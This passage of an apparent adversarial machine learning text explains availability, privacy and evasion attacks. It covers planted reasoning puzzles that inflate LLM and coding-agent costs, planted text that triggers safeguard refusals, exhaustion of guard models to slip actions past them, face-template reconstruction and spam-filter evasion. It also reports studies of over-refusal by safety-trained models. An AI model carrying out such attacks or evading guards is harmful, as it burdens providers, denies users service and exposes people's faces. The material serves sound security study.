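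Sponge examples had much less effect on image classifiers. These usually scale every picture to a fixed size and then do the same operations on it, so an attacker can add work only by reducing the number of zeros in the computation, which some chips skip. Sponge images raised energy use by 1% to 3% in a simulation of such a chip, and the differences were too small to measure reliably on a real graphics processor. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a sponge example might slow a self-driving car's vision system enough to cause a crash, but their results give little reason to expect that from the image networks they tested.

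The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service, knowing nothing about how it worked and measuring only the response time. In four separate runs, inputs of 50 characters raised that time from about one millisecond to as much as six seconds. Some translations were thousands of characters long. The 6,000-fold increase is far above anything in the table, partly because the ordinary response was so fast. The service also seems to have stored earlier answers, which complicates any comparison, but six seconds is a long time to process 50 characters. The tests took about 200,000 queries, though an attacker can try a good sponge example again on the same system or on another. Sponge examples made for one translation model and sent to three others raised energy use on a graphics processor by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

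These figures help to answer the objection that flooding a server is easier. Suppose that a share $p$ of all requests are sponge examples and that each costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary request. A server that was already fully occupied can then handle only

$$\frac{1}{1 + p(k-1)}$$

of its former number of requests. With $k = 30$, 1% of sponge examples reduces the capacity to 78%, and 10% reduces it to 26%. An attacker with ordinary requests would need to send 30 times as many to cause the same load. A limit on the number of requests per user stops that flood much more easily than it stops the sponge examples.

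An indiscriminate version of this attack slows the service for everyone who uses it. The provider also pays for the extra electricity, because it usually charges by the query rather than by the energy used. A targeted version goes after one device, for example by draining the battery of a particular person's phone with messages that take a lot of energy to process.

### Correct answers after needless reasoning

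Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker more opportunity to waste computation. The length of this reasoning varies a great deal and is often greater than necessary even without an attack. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these models can produce long and repetitive reasoning for a sum like 2 + 3.

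*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes models do needless reasoning when answering other people's questions. The attacker plants an unrelated puzzle in a web page or other outside source that an application consults before answering. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model reads the source and works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning before answering. Puzzles that are easier for people can take a model more reasoning. On average, three models spent about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku and 9,000 on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably because a Sudoku has many small steps that a model can check and recheck.

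On questions about short Wikipedia passages, the puzzle made OpenAI's o1 model use 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160, or 46 times as many, though the model still got every answer right. On a set of harder questions, the increase was only sixfold. But the puzzle added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on all five sets of questions, so the ratio mostly reflects how little reasoning the question needed without it, and the number of added tokens is a better measure of the damage. On one set, GPT-5 used about 3,000 more tokens per question, which costs three cents at the price Kumar and colleagues give, or $30,000 for a million questions.

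Accuracy didn't always hold up as well as it did on the short passages. The attack made eight of nine models less accurate at solving murder mysteries, by 2 to 14 percentage points. But an attacker doesn't need these errors and prefers to avoid them, because a wrong answer might lead someone to investigate.

If every answer is correct, there are no false positives or false negatives. In the earlier example of 2,000 messages, a spam filter under this kind of attack would have the same figures as one that nobody was attacking. Defining an availability attack as one that works through false positives therefore excludes it. Biggio and Roli's definition, based on whether the attack compromises functions that legitimate users rely on, can include it, but a higher bill alone doesn't deny anyone service. The attack denies service once the delay becomes too long, or the application reaches a spending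 limit and stops answering. Shumailov and colleagues noted in their 2020 study that the US standards institute's draft on adversarial machine learning mentioned availability but gave no examples of attacks on it.

The company that runs the application pays the model's provider for every token, while its users often pay nothing extra because many applications are free or have a fixed monthly price. An attacker who wants to hurt one company would plant the puzzle in pages that mainly that company's application reads, such as its product manual. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker can put the same general puzzle on many popular pages and raise costs for anyone whose model reads them.

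Newer models are still vulnerable, but whether they are more vulnerable, as Kumar and colleagues conclude, depends on which older model they are compared with. Under attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 tokens and o3-mini 2,180, although both needed 560 without an attack. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. But o1, which is older than all four, used 7,150 on the same questions. The effect on coding agents varied widely. With a puzzle planted in the files they read, Claude Code used up to 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens and OpenCode up to 12.7 times as many, though the programs both agents produced still passed all the tests.

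### Limits on computation

Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring how much energy or time ordinary inputs take and cutting off any input that takes far more. If 10% of requests are sponge examples, a cut-off at three times the ordinary energy or time would leave the server in the earlier calculation with 83% of its capacity instead of 26%. The attacker can still waste some computing power, but the cut-off sets a known limit on the waste per request.

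The limit also cuts off legitimate inputs that need a lot of computation, such as text full of rare technical terms. Raising it lets more of these through but also lets an attacker waste more computation. The limit is a good way to protect a phone's battery, because an occasional error message does little harm. Systems that have to react in time, such as those in cars, can't simply give up on an input, so their designers have to plan for the slowest case and provide a safe action for when no answer arrives.

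A limit is harder to set for a reasoning model, because some questions need thousands of tokens. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, basing the limit on the user's question alone, which the attacker can't change, rather than on the page that may contain the puzzle. They tested three guard programs that look for malicious text, and none flagged the puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. Having a model rewrite the page first brought reasoning down to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal level, but only 40% to 50% of the answers were then correct, compared with 60% without an attack or a defence. The rewriting probably lost some of the facts the questions were about.

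### Making a filter refuse harmless requests

Companies that offer language models usually try to block harmful requests by training the model to refuse them or having a separate guard model check each one. Most research on attacking these safeguards has focused on causing false negatives. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for ways to cause false positives instead. Their attacker adds a short piece of text to another person's requests, so that the safeguard rejects them and the person can no longer use the service. This attack fits the false-positive definition of an availability attack exactly, unlike the attacks on computation.

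An attacker who knew all the parameters of Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, could make it block more than 97% of harmless requests by adding text that didn't look harmful. An attacker who could only send queries could get about 85% blocked under favourable conditions. GPT-4o was much more resistant and refused less than 16%. The newest of the three Llama Guard versions tested was the easiest to attack this way, which suggests that its developers had concentrated on reducing the number of harmful requests it missed.

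To add the text, the attacker must exploit a flaw in the victim's software or trick the victim into installing a doctored request template. Someone with that much access could often just stop the program from working, so the guess that Barreno and colleagues made in 2010 is still somewhat plausible. But refusals triggered through the safeguard look like the provider's policy, so the victim may not suspect an attack.

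Attacks on assistants that look up documents avoid this difficulty, because the attacker only has to add a text to the collection the assistant searches. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes blocking an answer with a single planted document. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted texts that set off the assistant's own safeguards whenever it retrieved them for a chosen question. The simplest version of the attack worked on 65% to 97% of one set of questions, depending on the model, and on 25% to 69% of two others. The researchers left out questions the assistants couldn't answer anyway, but they counted answers like "I don't know" as successes, so some successes may not be false positives of a safeguard. The models they tested are also now old.

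A targeted attacker might use this to stop a shop's assistant from answering questions about one product, while an indiscriminate one would try to make it refuse everything. The attack of Zhang and colleagues is harder to classify because it targets only the person whose software the attacker has altered, but blocks almost any request that person makes. All these attacks first harm the users, who lose the service, and later harm the provider if those users leave.

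Safeguards also reject harmless requests when nobody is attacking. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to the examples that teach a model to refuse. A harmful request in the training data may begin with "Can you help me", and the model can learn to associate that phrase, as well as the harmful part, with refusal. The SpamBayes dictionary attack created this kind of association on purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in defending computer networks, and found that models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained words typical of attackers. Telling the models that the work was authorised made refusal more likely. The paper calls the result "safety-induced denial-of-service", though without an attacker it is an ordinary error rather than a violation.

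### What a higher threshold lets in

A provider whose filter blocks too many harmless requests can raise its threshold. Let $s$ be a request's harm score and $t$ the threshold at which the filter blocks it. The two error rates are

$$\mathrm{FP}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \mathrm{FN}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{harmful}).$$

Raising $t$ lowers the first rate or leaves it unchanged. It cannot lower the second, because every harmful request that scored below the old threshold still gets through, along with any that scored between the old threshold and the new one.

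Suppose that harmless requests score 30 on average and harmful ones 70, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker then adds text that raises the score of every harmless request by 20 points.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked, no attack | Harmless requests blocked, under attack | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 16% | 16% |
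| 70 | less than 0.01% | 2.3% | 50% |

To get the false positives back down to 2.3%, the provider has to raise the threshold by the same 20 points, and the filter then accepts half of all harmful requests. If the attacker has altered only one customer's requests, the provider would let in harmful requests from everybody to restore service to that customer. Finding and removing the added text would be better. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the software by hand when an unusual number of requests fail.

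They also tested two existing defences, one of which randomly changes each request before checking it. Both reduced the effect of the attack, but the guard models then caught less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. These defences made both kinds of error worse, whereas a higher threshold reduces one and increases the other.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that most models refuse more harmless requests as training makes them safer against harmful ones. A filter that refused everything would block every harmful request, so its success against harmful requests means little without its false positive rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that the combination of defences with the best safety figure on Google's Gemini models also refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

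Better judgement would reduce both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues think that GPT-4o resisted their attack because it reasons about a request, although GPT-4o normally answers without the long hidden reasoning of a model like o1. Some guard models reason at length before they decide, and an attacker can exhaust them by making them reason for much longer. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such guards produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual, with delays up to 148 times as long. They also found that limiting the guard's reasoning forces its owner to choose between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate ones. If the owner lets unchecked actions through, an attacker can exhaust the guard to get a harmful action past it, and the attack on availability becomes a way to violate integrity.

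## Reconstructing an enrolled face from a recognition system's answers

The attacks described so far caused wrong answers, late answers or refusals. An attacker who wants to know what a user of a face recognition system looks like needs none of these, because the system's correct answers already contain the information. Biggio and colleagues used an attack of this kind as their example of a targeted privacy violation. (Someone who fools a lock with a fake fingerprint starts from the other end, since they must have got hold of the trait already.)

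Users enrol by giving the system a photo. A program called a feature extractor turns the photo into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and the system stores the template. When someone later claims to be that user, the system makes a template from a new photo, compares it with the stored one, and accepts the claim if the match score is high enough.

Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, showed that an attacker can reconstruct an enrolled face without ever seeing the stored template, so encrypting the template doesn't help. Companies that sold these systems had said that nobody could turn a template back into a picture. A template took up only a few hundred bytes, in a secret format, and recorded features rather than pixels. Many people therefore treated templates as anonymous data, like the scrambled passwords a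 website keeps.

### Following the match score uphill

Researchers call the method hill climbing, and Soutar had described it for biometric systems in 1999. The attacker makes small changes to a picture and keeps the ones that raise the score. Adler's attacker knows only the number of the target's record and can ask the system to compare any picture with it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects photos of other people, lines up their eyes and computes 300 *eigenfaces* from them. An eigenface is a face-like pattern that captures one common way in which faces differ. Adding the right amount of each to an average face gives a rough likeness of most people.
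2. The attacker submits the collected photos and starts from the one with the highest score.
3. The attacker adds one eigenface to the current picture in six different amounts, submits the six results and keeps the best.
4. The attacker repeats this with other eigenfaces until the score stops rising.

The eigenfaces reduce the search from 30,000 pixel values to 300 amounts. In Adler's first experiment, the score rose from 0.72, which indicated two very different people, to 0.94, a very probable match. It levelled off after about 2,500 rounds, or 15,000 comparisons. Most of the changes were to the eyebrows, nose and mouth. The hair, the ears and the width of the face hardly changed, probably because the template contained no information about them.

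Adler (2003) also attacked three commercial programs, using ten different starting faces. After about 4,000 rounds, or 24,000 comparisons, the programs accepted all the resulting pictures at a setting that admits one impostor in a thousand. The average of the ten results was blurred and looked younger than the target, but Adler found the resemblance surprisingly good.

An attacker who only wanted to get in could have submitted photos of strangers. At that setting, the system would accept one after about 1,000 tries on average. The extra comparisons in this attack were used to produce a likeness of the target.

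*Hill-Climbing Attack to an Eigenface-Based Face Verification System* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2009) measured this trade-off on 200 accounts. The attacker submits templates instead of pictures. Each round, the attacker draws 25 random templates that resemble those of people in general, keeps the five with the best scores, and draws the next 25 from a mixture of the general pattern and those five. The table compares the average number of comparisons in a successful attack with the number that random guessing would take.

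| Impostors admitted | Genuine users rejected | Accounts broken | Comparisons, hill climbing | Comparisons, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 99% | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 30% | 98.5% | 1,068 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 86% | 4,492 | 10,000 |

At the loosest setting, hill climbing needs almost as many comparisons as guessing, though guessing also requires a collection of a thousand or more real faces. At the strictest setting, the attack broke every account that its owner could have used. It failed on 28 others, whose enrolment photos varied so much that their owners' later photos didn't pass either. *On the vulnerability of face verification systems to hill-climbing attacks* reports that the same method also broke over 85% of accounts on a system that compares parts of the face.

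### Rounding the score

Hill climbing works only if the attacker can see small improvements in the match score. In 2001 the BioAPI consortium, an industry group that wrote a standard for biometric software, recommended that systems round their scores. If a system rounds scores down to whole numbers, a change that raises the true score from 7.3 to 7.4 leaves the reported score at 7, and the attacker can't tell that it helped.

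*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) describes a way round this. The attacker first adds just enough random noise to one quarter of the picture to lower the true score from 7.3 to 6.95, so that the answer drops to 6. The attacker then tries changes in the diagonally opposite quarter, so that the noise and the changes don't interfere with each other. A change worth 0.1 now lifts the score to 7.05 and the answer back to 7. The attacker keeps that change, removes the noise and moves on to another part of the picture.

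Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on an ordinary computer. Adler reported the results as the probability that the picture and the record belong to the same person. In a typical run, this probability rose from 23% to 99.8% with almost no rounding, 99.7% with moderate rounding and 97.8% with the coarsest rounding, where a single step in the score could change it by 10.6 percentage points. The picture produced under the coarsest rounding would have failed even at a setting that admits one impostor in a hundred. But rounding this coarsely also removes much of the information that makes a score useful to the system's owner, and Adler expected a better search to raise the final scores.

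### The fewest answers that could be enough

A simple count shows why rounding can't do more. Suppose every answer has $k$ possible values and the attacker sends $q$ queries, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers. There are at most $k^q$ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads the attacker to one final guess. If the secret is equally likely to be any of $2^n$ values, the attacker can be right about at most $k^q$ of them, so

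$$P(\text{correct guess}) \le \frac{k^q}{2^n}.$$

To be certain of success, the attacker needs $k^q \ge 2^n$, or

$$q \ge \frac{n}{\log_2 k}.$$

An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. Recovering a 128-bit secret takes at least 128 yes/no answers, or 16 answers with 256 levels, which carry 8 bits each. An attacker who stops after 120 yes/no answers succeeds at most once in 256 attempts. Rounding a score from 1,000 levels to 10 cuts the maximum per answer from about 10 bits to 3.3, so it only triples the minimum number of queries.

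Yes/no answers usually carry much less than one bit, because the attacker can often predict them. If an answer is "yes" with probability $p$, the average information in it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A yes-or-no answer carries an average of 1 bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If the system accepts one guess in 10,000, a "yes" carries 13.3 bits but is rare, and a "no" carries 0.00014 bits, so the average is about 0.0015 bits. If every guess had those odds, an attacker would need at least 87,000 answers to learn 128 bits.

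A well-designed password check keeps an attacker in this position, because a nearly correct password fails in the same way as a completely wrong one. A face recognition system, however, has to accept pictures that are merely close to the enrolled one. Once the attacker has found one accepted picture, they can submit others near the limit of what the system accepts, where acceptance and rejection are about equally likely.

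### Solving for the template

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, turned this into an attack that needs only yes/no answers. The attack targets systems that keep templates encrypted even while comparing them. A template with $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the system accepts every point within a certain distance of the enrolled template, so the accepted points form a ball centred on it.

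The attacker submits the templates of strangers until one gets in, which takes $1/\text{FMR}$ attempts on average, where FMR is the false match rate, the share of impostors the system admits. From this point inside the ball, the attacker picks a random direction, goes far enough to be outside, and finds the surface by halving the distance $P$ times. In two dimensions, three points on a circle are enough to find its centre. In $d$ dimensions it takes $d+1$ points, so the expected total is

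$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}} + P(d+1).$$

With 512 numbers in a template, 20 halvings and a false match rate of 0.1%, the attack takes 1,000 blind guesses and 10,260 halving steps, or 11,260 attempts in total. The guesses yield about 11 bits altogether, while each halving step can yield up to one bit. The reconstructed templates were almost exact.

If the system returns scores, the attacker doesn't need to search for the surface. Each score gives the distance between a submitted template $q_i$ and the enrolled template $f$:

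$$\lVert f - q_i \rVert^2 = s_i.$$

Subtracting one such equation from the others removes the squared term $\lVert f\rVert^2$ and leaves ordinary linear equations, which a computer solves at once. This took 513 queries. Hill climbing on the same systems got close enough to pass after 4,000 queries but was still far from the exact template. (An attacker can also use equations to copy a model's own parameters.)

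Both of these attacks assume that the attacker can submit templates directly, for example by controlling the camera's software, and can run the feature extractor. Someone who can only send photos to an online service can do neither, and typically has to pay for each query and stay under a query limit. Earlier score-based searches used between 4,000 and 50,000 queries per face. Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, needed only 100, but Amazon's service accepted their pictures just over 20% of the time.

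*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) improved that attack. Well-trained face recognition networks arrange faces in much the same way, so the attacker can do the calculations on their own copy of a public network. The attacker submits 100 fixed pictures and treats each score as a linear equation for the target's template. A hundred equations can't determine the template's 512 numbers, so Kim and colleagues chose pictures that lie along the directions in which faces differ most. They also corrected for differences between the public network and the one under attack, and trained a better program for turning templates into pictures.

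With 100 queries per person, 92.8% of the reconstructed faces passed Amazon's service at a threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. When Kim and colleagues repeated the 2024 attack, 0.33% passed. At thresholds of 80 (the default) and 90, 60 queries were nearly always enough. The query pictures are the same for every target and don't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker doesn't send a series of gradually improving faces that the service could detect.

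Getting a picture accepted takes far less information than recovering a template. Suppose no picture would pass for more than one user in a million. After $q$ yes/no answers, an attacker can end up with one of at most $2^q$ pictures, which together pass for at most $2^q$ millionths of all users. An attacker who must always get in therefore needs at least 20 answers. No known attack comes close to this minimum with yes/no answers, but it helps to explain why 100 scores can be enough.

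Hiding the scores would stop this attack, though Kim and colleagues note that a developer with access to the raw responses would still see them. They had more success with a network designed to arrange faces differently from public ones, which cut the attack's success rate to 0.13% at a setting that admits one impostor in a million. They tested it against only one public network, so an attacker who found one more similar to the target might do better.

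### Faces from a classifier's training data

A neural network that names the people in photos learns each face from labelled examples and stores no enrolled templates. An attacker may want to find out what was in those examples, and researchers call this kind of attack *model inversion*. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, trained three networks to recognise 40 people from seven photos each. Their attacker knows a person's name and starts from a blank image. Using the gradient, as in the attacks on image classifiers, the attacker changes the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence that the image shows that person.

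The researchers tested whether the reconstructed faces were recognizable by asking paid workers to pick the person out of five photos or say that none matched. With images from the simplest network, the workers identified the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five. The two more complex networks gave blurrier images and worse results.

These attackers could see the whole network. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient by changing each of the 10,304 pixels in turn, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. This method was practical for the simplest network, which took about six steps. One of the others took about 3,100 steps, so reconstructing one face would take over 60 million queries and about 50 days.

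Fredrikson and colleagues found that the attack produced no recognisable face when the confidence was rounded to the nearest 0.05. They concluded that rounding was a simple and effective defence, but they hadn't tested an attack adapted to it. Adler had published such an attack for match scores 11 years earlier. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack (2020)* also reports that rounding failed to stop a search that evolves faces over many generations.

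A system that rounds its confidence scores as far as possible returns only a name, and Fredrikson and colleagues thought that reconstructing a face from names alone would seem impossible. *Robust Privacy* (2026) recounts that Kahla and others did it in 2022 by making small changes to an image and recording which ones changed the label. The attacker tries images at a fixed distance all around the current one. The images that keep the target's name indicate the direction of the middle of the target's region, which is the set of images the system gives that name, and the attacker moves that way. Near the edge of the region, images often keep the name and often lose it, so the answers there provide much more information than answers to blind guesses would.

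This attack needs an image that the system already labels with the target's name, and it can take millions of queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025) considers that impractical for a network that recognizes many people, and instead aims to compromise as many of them as possible with few queries. Its attacker sends a set of faces, sees which names come up most often and reconstructs those people's faces. This makes the privacy violation indiscriminate rather than targeted, because the attacker no longer chooses the victims.

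An attack that sees only labels can't recover a particular training photo. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) describes the aim of such an attack as recovering a representative input for the label. How much this input reveals depends on what the label stands for. A representative image for the label "dog" reveals nothing about any particular dog, but if each label is one person, the image shows what that person looks like.

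### The person's face, or any face that passes

Whether a reconstruction is accurate enough to count as a privacy violation depends on how one measures accuracy. If the measure is the system's own match score, a reconstruction succeeds when the system accepts it. That is an integrity violation, but the attacker may have learned nothing about the person's appearance.

An image can get a high match score without looking like the enrolled person. In *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems*, Adler (2005) attacked a simplified system that releases a secret code only to the enrolled face. Hill climbing reached a perfect score of 1.0 with images that didn't look much like the enrolled person. Other photos of that person typically scored between 0.82 and 0.86. The faces that Amazon's service accepted from Kim and colleagues also look unlike their targets, and some scored higher than a second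 real photo of the target.

A harder test is to show the reconstruction to a different recognition program, or to compare it with a photo that the attacked system never used. Rahimi and colleagues recovered templates from yes/no answers, turned them into pictures, and ran both tests. Each column gives the results of attacking a system built on ArcFace or FaceNet, two widely used feature extractors. The systems were set to admit 0.1% of impostors.

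| Test of the reconstructed picture | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same photo enrolled, same program | 99% | 100% |
| Another photo of the person, same program | 77.3% | 95% |
| Same photo enrolled, other program | 69% | 48.6% |
| Another photo of the person, other program | 55% | 33.6% |

Even the lowest figure is 336 times what a stranger's photo would achieve, so the pictures must contain a good deal of real information about the person. But a third to a half of the pictures that the attacked program accepted didn't pass as the same person elsewhere.

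A reconstruction can also be accepted by two networks without resembling the right person. Researchers studying model inversion usually measure success with a second network trained on the same private photos. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that didn't show the right person and found that one such network still accepted 89% of them, but fewer than 1% of random photos of strangers. These images are adversarial examples in reverse, because they keep the label while looking like someone else, whereas an ordinary adversarial example gets a new label while looking unchanged to a person.

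Ho and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that can compare pictures, to judge the results of 27 attack set-ups. The table shows four of these set-ups. The attacker's own pictures are the ones from which the attack program learns what faces look like in general.

| Attack | Attacker's own pictures | Success according to the second network | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
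| LOMMA | From the same collection as the victims' | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| PLGMI | From the same collection as the victims' | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| IFGMI | Ordinary photos from elsewhere | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | Faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |

Gemini recognised about 94% of genuine pairs and wrongly matched 4.4% of pairs of different people, so the 1.6% in the last row is not evidence of any likeness. The first two rows show that the attack is a real danger when the attacker starts with suitable pictures.

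An attacker who gets only a poor picture may still have learned a lot. With a near-exact template like those Rahimi and colleagues recovered, an attacker who can run the feature extractor could identify the person by comparing the template with photos from the web, without reconstructing a face.

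## Finding a way past a filter with few queries

A spammer who sends test messages to a filter learns about it in order to get an advertisement delivered, so the attack is an integrity violation, whereas someone who reconstructs a face wants the information itself. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how little such a spammer needs to learn. An attacker who knows a linear filter's weights can pick the most useful word changes. Their spammer doesn't know the weights and sees only whether each message gets through, for example by sending mail to their own account on the same service. Lowd and Meek called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

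### The cheapest message that gets through

The spammer has an ideal message $x^a$, the one that would sell the most, but the filter blocks it. Every change makes it less effective. The cost of sending $x$ instead is

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the cost of changing it by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. In the simplest version every change costs 1, so the cost is the number of words that the spammer adds or disguises.

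Let $c(x) = 0$ mean that the classifier accepts $x$. The cheapest accepted input then costs

$$\mathrm{MAC} = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x),$$

which Lowd and Meek call the minimal adversarial cost. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, so getting something accepted takes no queries at all. The hard part is getting something accepted that still sells.

An attack succeeds if it always finds an accepted input that costs at most $k$ times the minimum, using a number of queries that is polynomial in the size of the problem. The size means the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. A polynomial number grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. This rules out trying every combination of 1,000 words, which would take $2^{1000}$ queries, but allows $1{,}000^3$, or a billion.

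### Two algorithms for linear classifiers

If the features can take any value, the lowest-cost way past a linear classifier is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose a company's filter blocks a file transfer if three times its size in gigabytes plus its speed in megabytes per second exceeds 18. A thief wants to send 4 gigabytes at 12 megabytes per second, which scores 24. Sending one gigabyte less costs the thief 2 units, and slowing down by one megabyte per second costs 1. Sending 2 gigabytes less lowers the score to 18 at a cost of 4. Slowing down by 6 megabytes per second does the same at a cost of 6, and any mixture costs something in between.

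The thief has to find the weights first. Starting from a blocked transfer, the thief changes one feature after another to match an accepted transfer until the filter's answer changes. The last feature changed, say the size, must have some weight. The thief uses repeated halving to find the size at which the answer changes, goes 1 gigabyte below it, and then raises the speed until the filter blocks the transfer again. If the speed has to rise by about 3 megabytes per second, a gigabyte counts three times as much as a megabyte per second. With more features, the thief repeats the last step for each one. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost with polynomially many queries.

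A word is either in a message or not, so a spammer can't measure its weight by gradually adding more of it. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. The spammer therefore starts from an accepted message and makes it more like the ideal one without trying to learn the weights, first by undoing every unnecessary change, then by replacing two changes with one wherever the filter still accepts the result.

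The five-word filter from the evasion example shows how this works. The advertisement contains "pills", "free" and "thanks", and the spammer starts from a legitimate message with "meeting", "attached" and "thanks", so the two differ in four words. The spammer adds "pills" and then "free", and the filter accepts the message both times, with scores of −1.2 and −0.1. The spammer next tries removing "meeting", removing "attached", and removing both while making each of the three other possible one-word changes to the advertisement. The filter blocks all five versions. After seven queries, the spammer still doesn't know any of the weights but has the full advertisement with two extra words, the fewest possible, although the message only barely passes the filter.

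When every change costs 1, the result is never more than twice as expensive as the cheapest message. Suppose the cheapest message has $m$ changes, which together lower the score by the required amount $R$. At least one of them must contribute $R/m$ or more. If the spammer's message has more than $2m$ changes and all are necessary, then leaving out any one of them lowers the total below $R$. The others make up at least $m$ pairs, so some pair contributes less than $R/m$, and the spammer can replace it with the one strong change. The search can't stop until the message has at most $2m$ changes. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two messages share.)

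### The attack on two spam filters

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One used naive Bayes, a common way to compute word weights, and the other used logistic regression, also called maximum entropy. Each had almost 290,000 features and blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The spammer could use only words from either a dictionary of 23,000 words or a list of 1,000 words. The table gives the median over 1,000 runs, with the largest value in brackets.

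| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Words changed | Cost relative to the cheapest message | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 (723) | 1.14 (1.5) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 (761) | 1.11 (1.5) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 (759) | 1.12 (1.5) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 (49) | 1.17 (1.5) | 119,000 (646,000) |
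| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 (72) | 1.11 (1.5) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 (64) | 1.16 (1.5) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The guarantee allowed up to twice the minimum number of word changes, but the messages came much closer to the minimum. Against the maximum entropy filter, the larger vocabulary saved the spammer two word changes but took about 110,000 more queries, which hardly seems worth it. That filter was easier to evade because it had more words with large weights, so a few changes were enough and the spammer had fewer changes to test.

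The figures leave out the runs in which the spammer couldn't begin because no exchange of words in the bodies of the two starting messages changed the filter's answer. This happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. A real spammer could try again with a different pair of messages.

### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory from linear classifiers to classifiers for which either the accepted or the blocked inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, a detector that accepts all traffic within a certain distance of the normal pattern has a convex accepted region, and a filter that blocks only inputs that break several linear rules at once has a convex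 blocked region.

Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost is again a weighted sum of changes. With two features, the inputs that cost exactly $C$ form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input. At each corner, only one feature differs from the ideal. The attacker queries the four corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, it must also block everything inside the diamond, because the blocked region is convex, so any accepted input costs more than $C$. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an input that gets past the filter at cost $C$. The attacker then tries a larger or smaller diamond, depending on the result, to narrow down the minimum cost.

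With $D$ features there are $2D$ corners, so $L$ rounds take at most $2DL$ queries. If the attacker knows that the minimum lies between $C^+$ and $C^-$ and is willing to pay up to $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, the number of rounds is

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

For 1,000 features, a minimum somewhere between 1 and 1,024, and a tolerance of 10%, $L$ is 7 and the attack takes at most 14,000 queries. With a better order of queries, the number grows in proportion to $L + D\sqrt{L}$ instead of $DL$, which also improves on Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers. No method can guarantee success with fewer than $D$ queries, here 1,000.

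If the accepted region is the convex one, evasion is harder, because an edge of the diamond can touch the region while all the corners lie outside it. Nelson and colleagues solve this case with random walks inside the accepted region, and the number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. For 1,000 features that is about $10^{15}$ queries, too many for any real attacker even though the growth is polynomial. If the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance instead of adding up the changes, evasion can take exponentially many queries even when the blocked region is convex.

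Reconstructing the whole boundary of a convex region generally takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier avoids this because they need just one accepted input that is close to the one they wanted to send. Stealing a model can therefore take many more queries than evading it, even if both attacks begin with the same kind of query. The gap is small for linear classifiers with continuous features, because an attacker using Lowd and Meek's method learns the important weights along the way.

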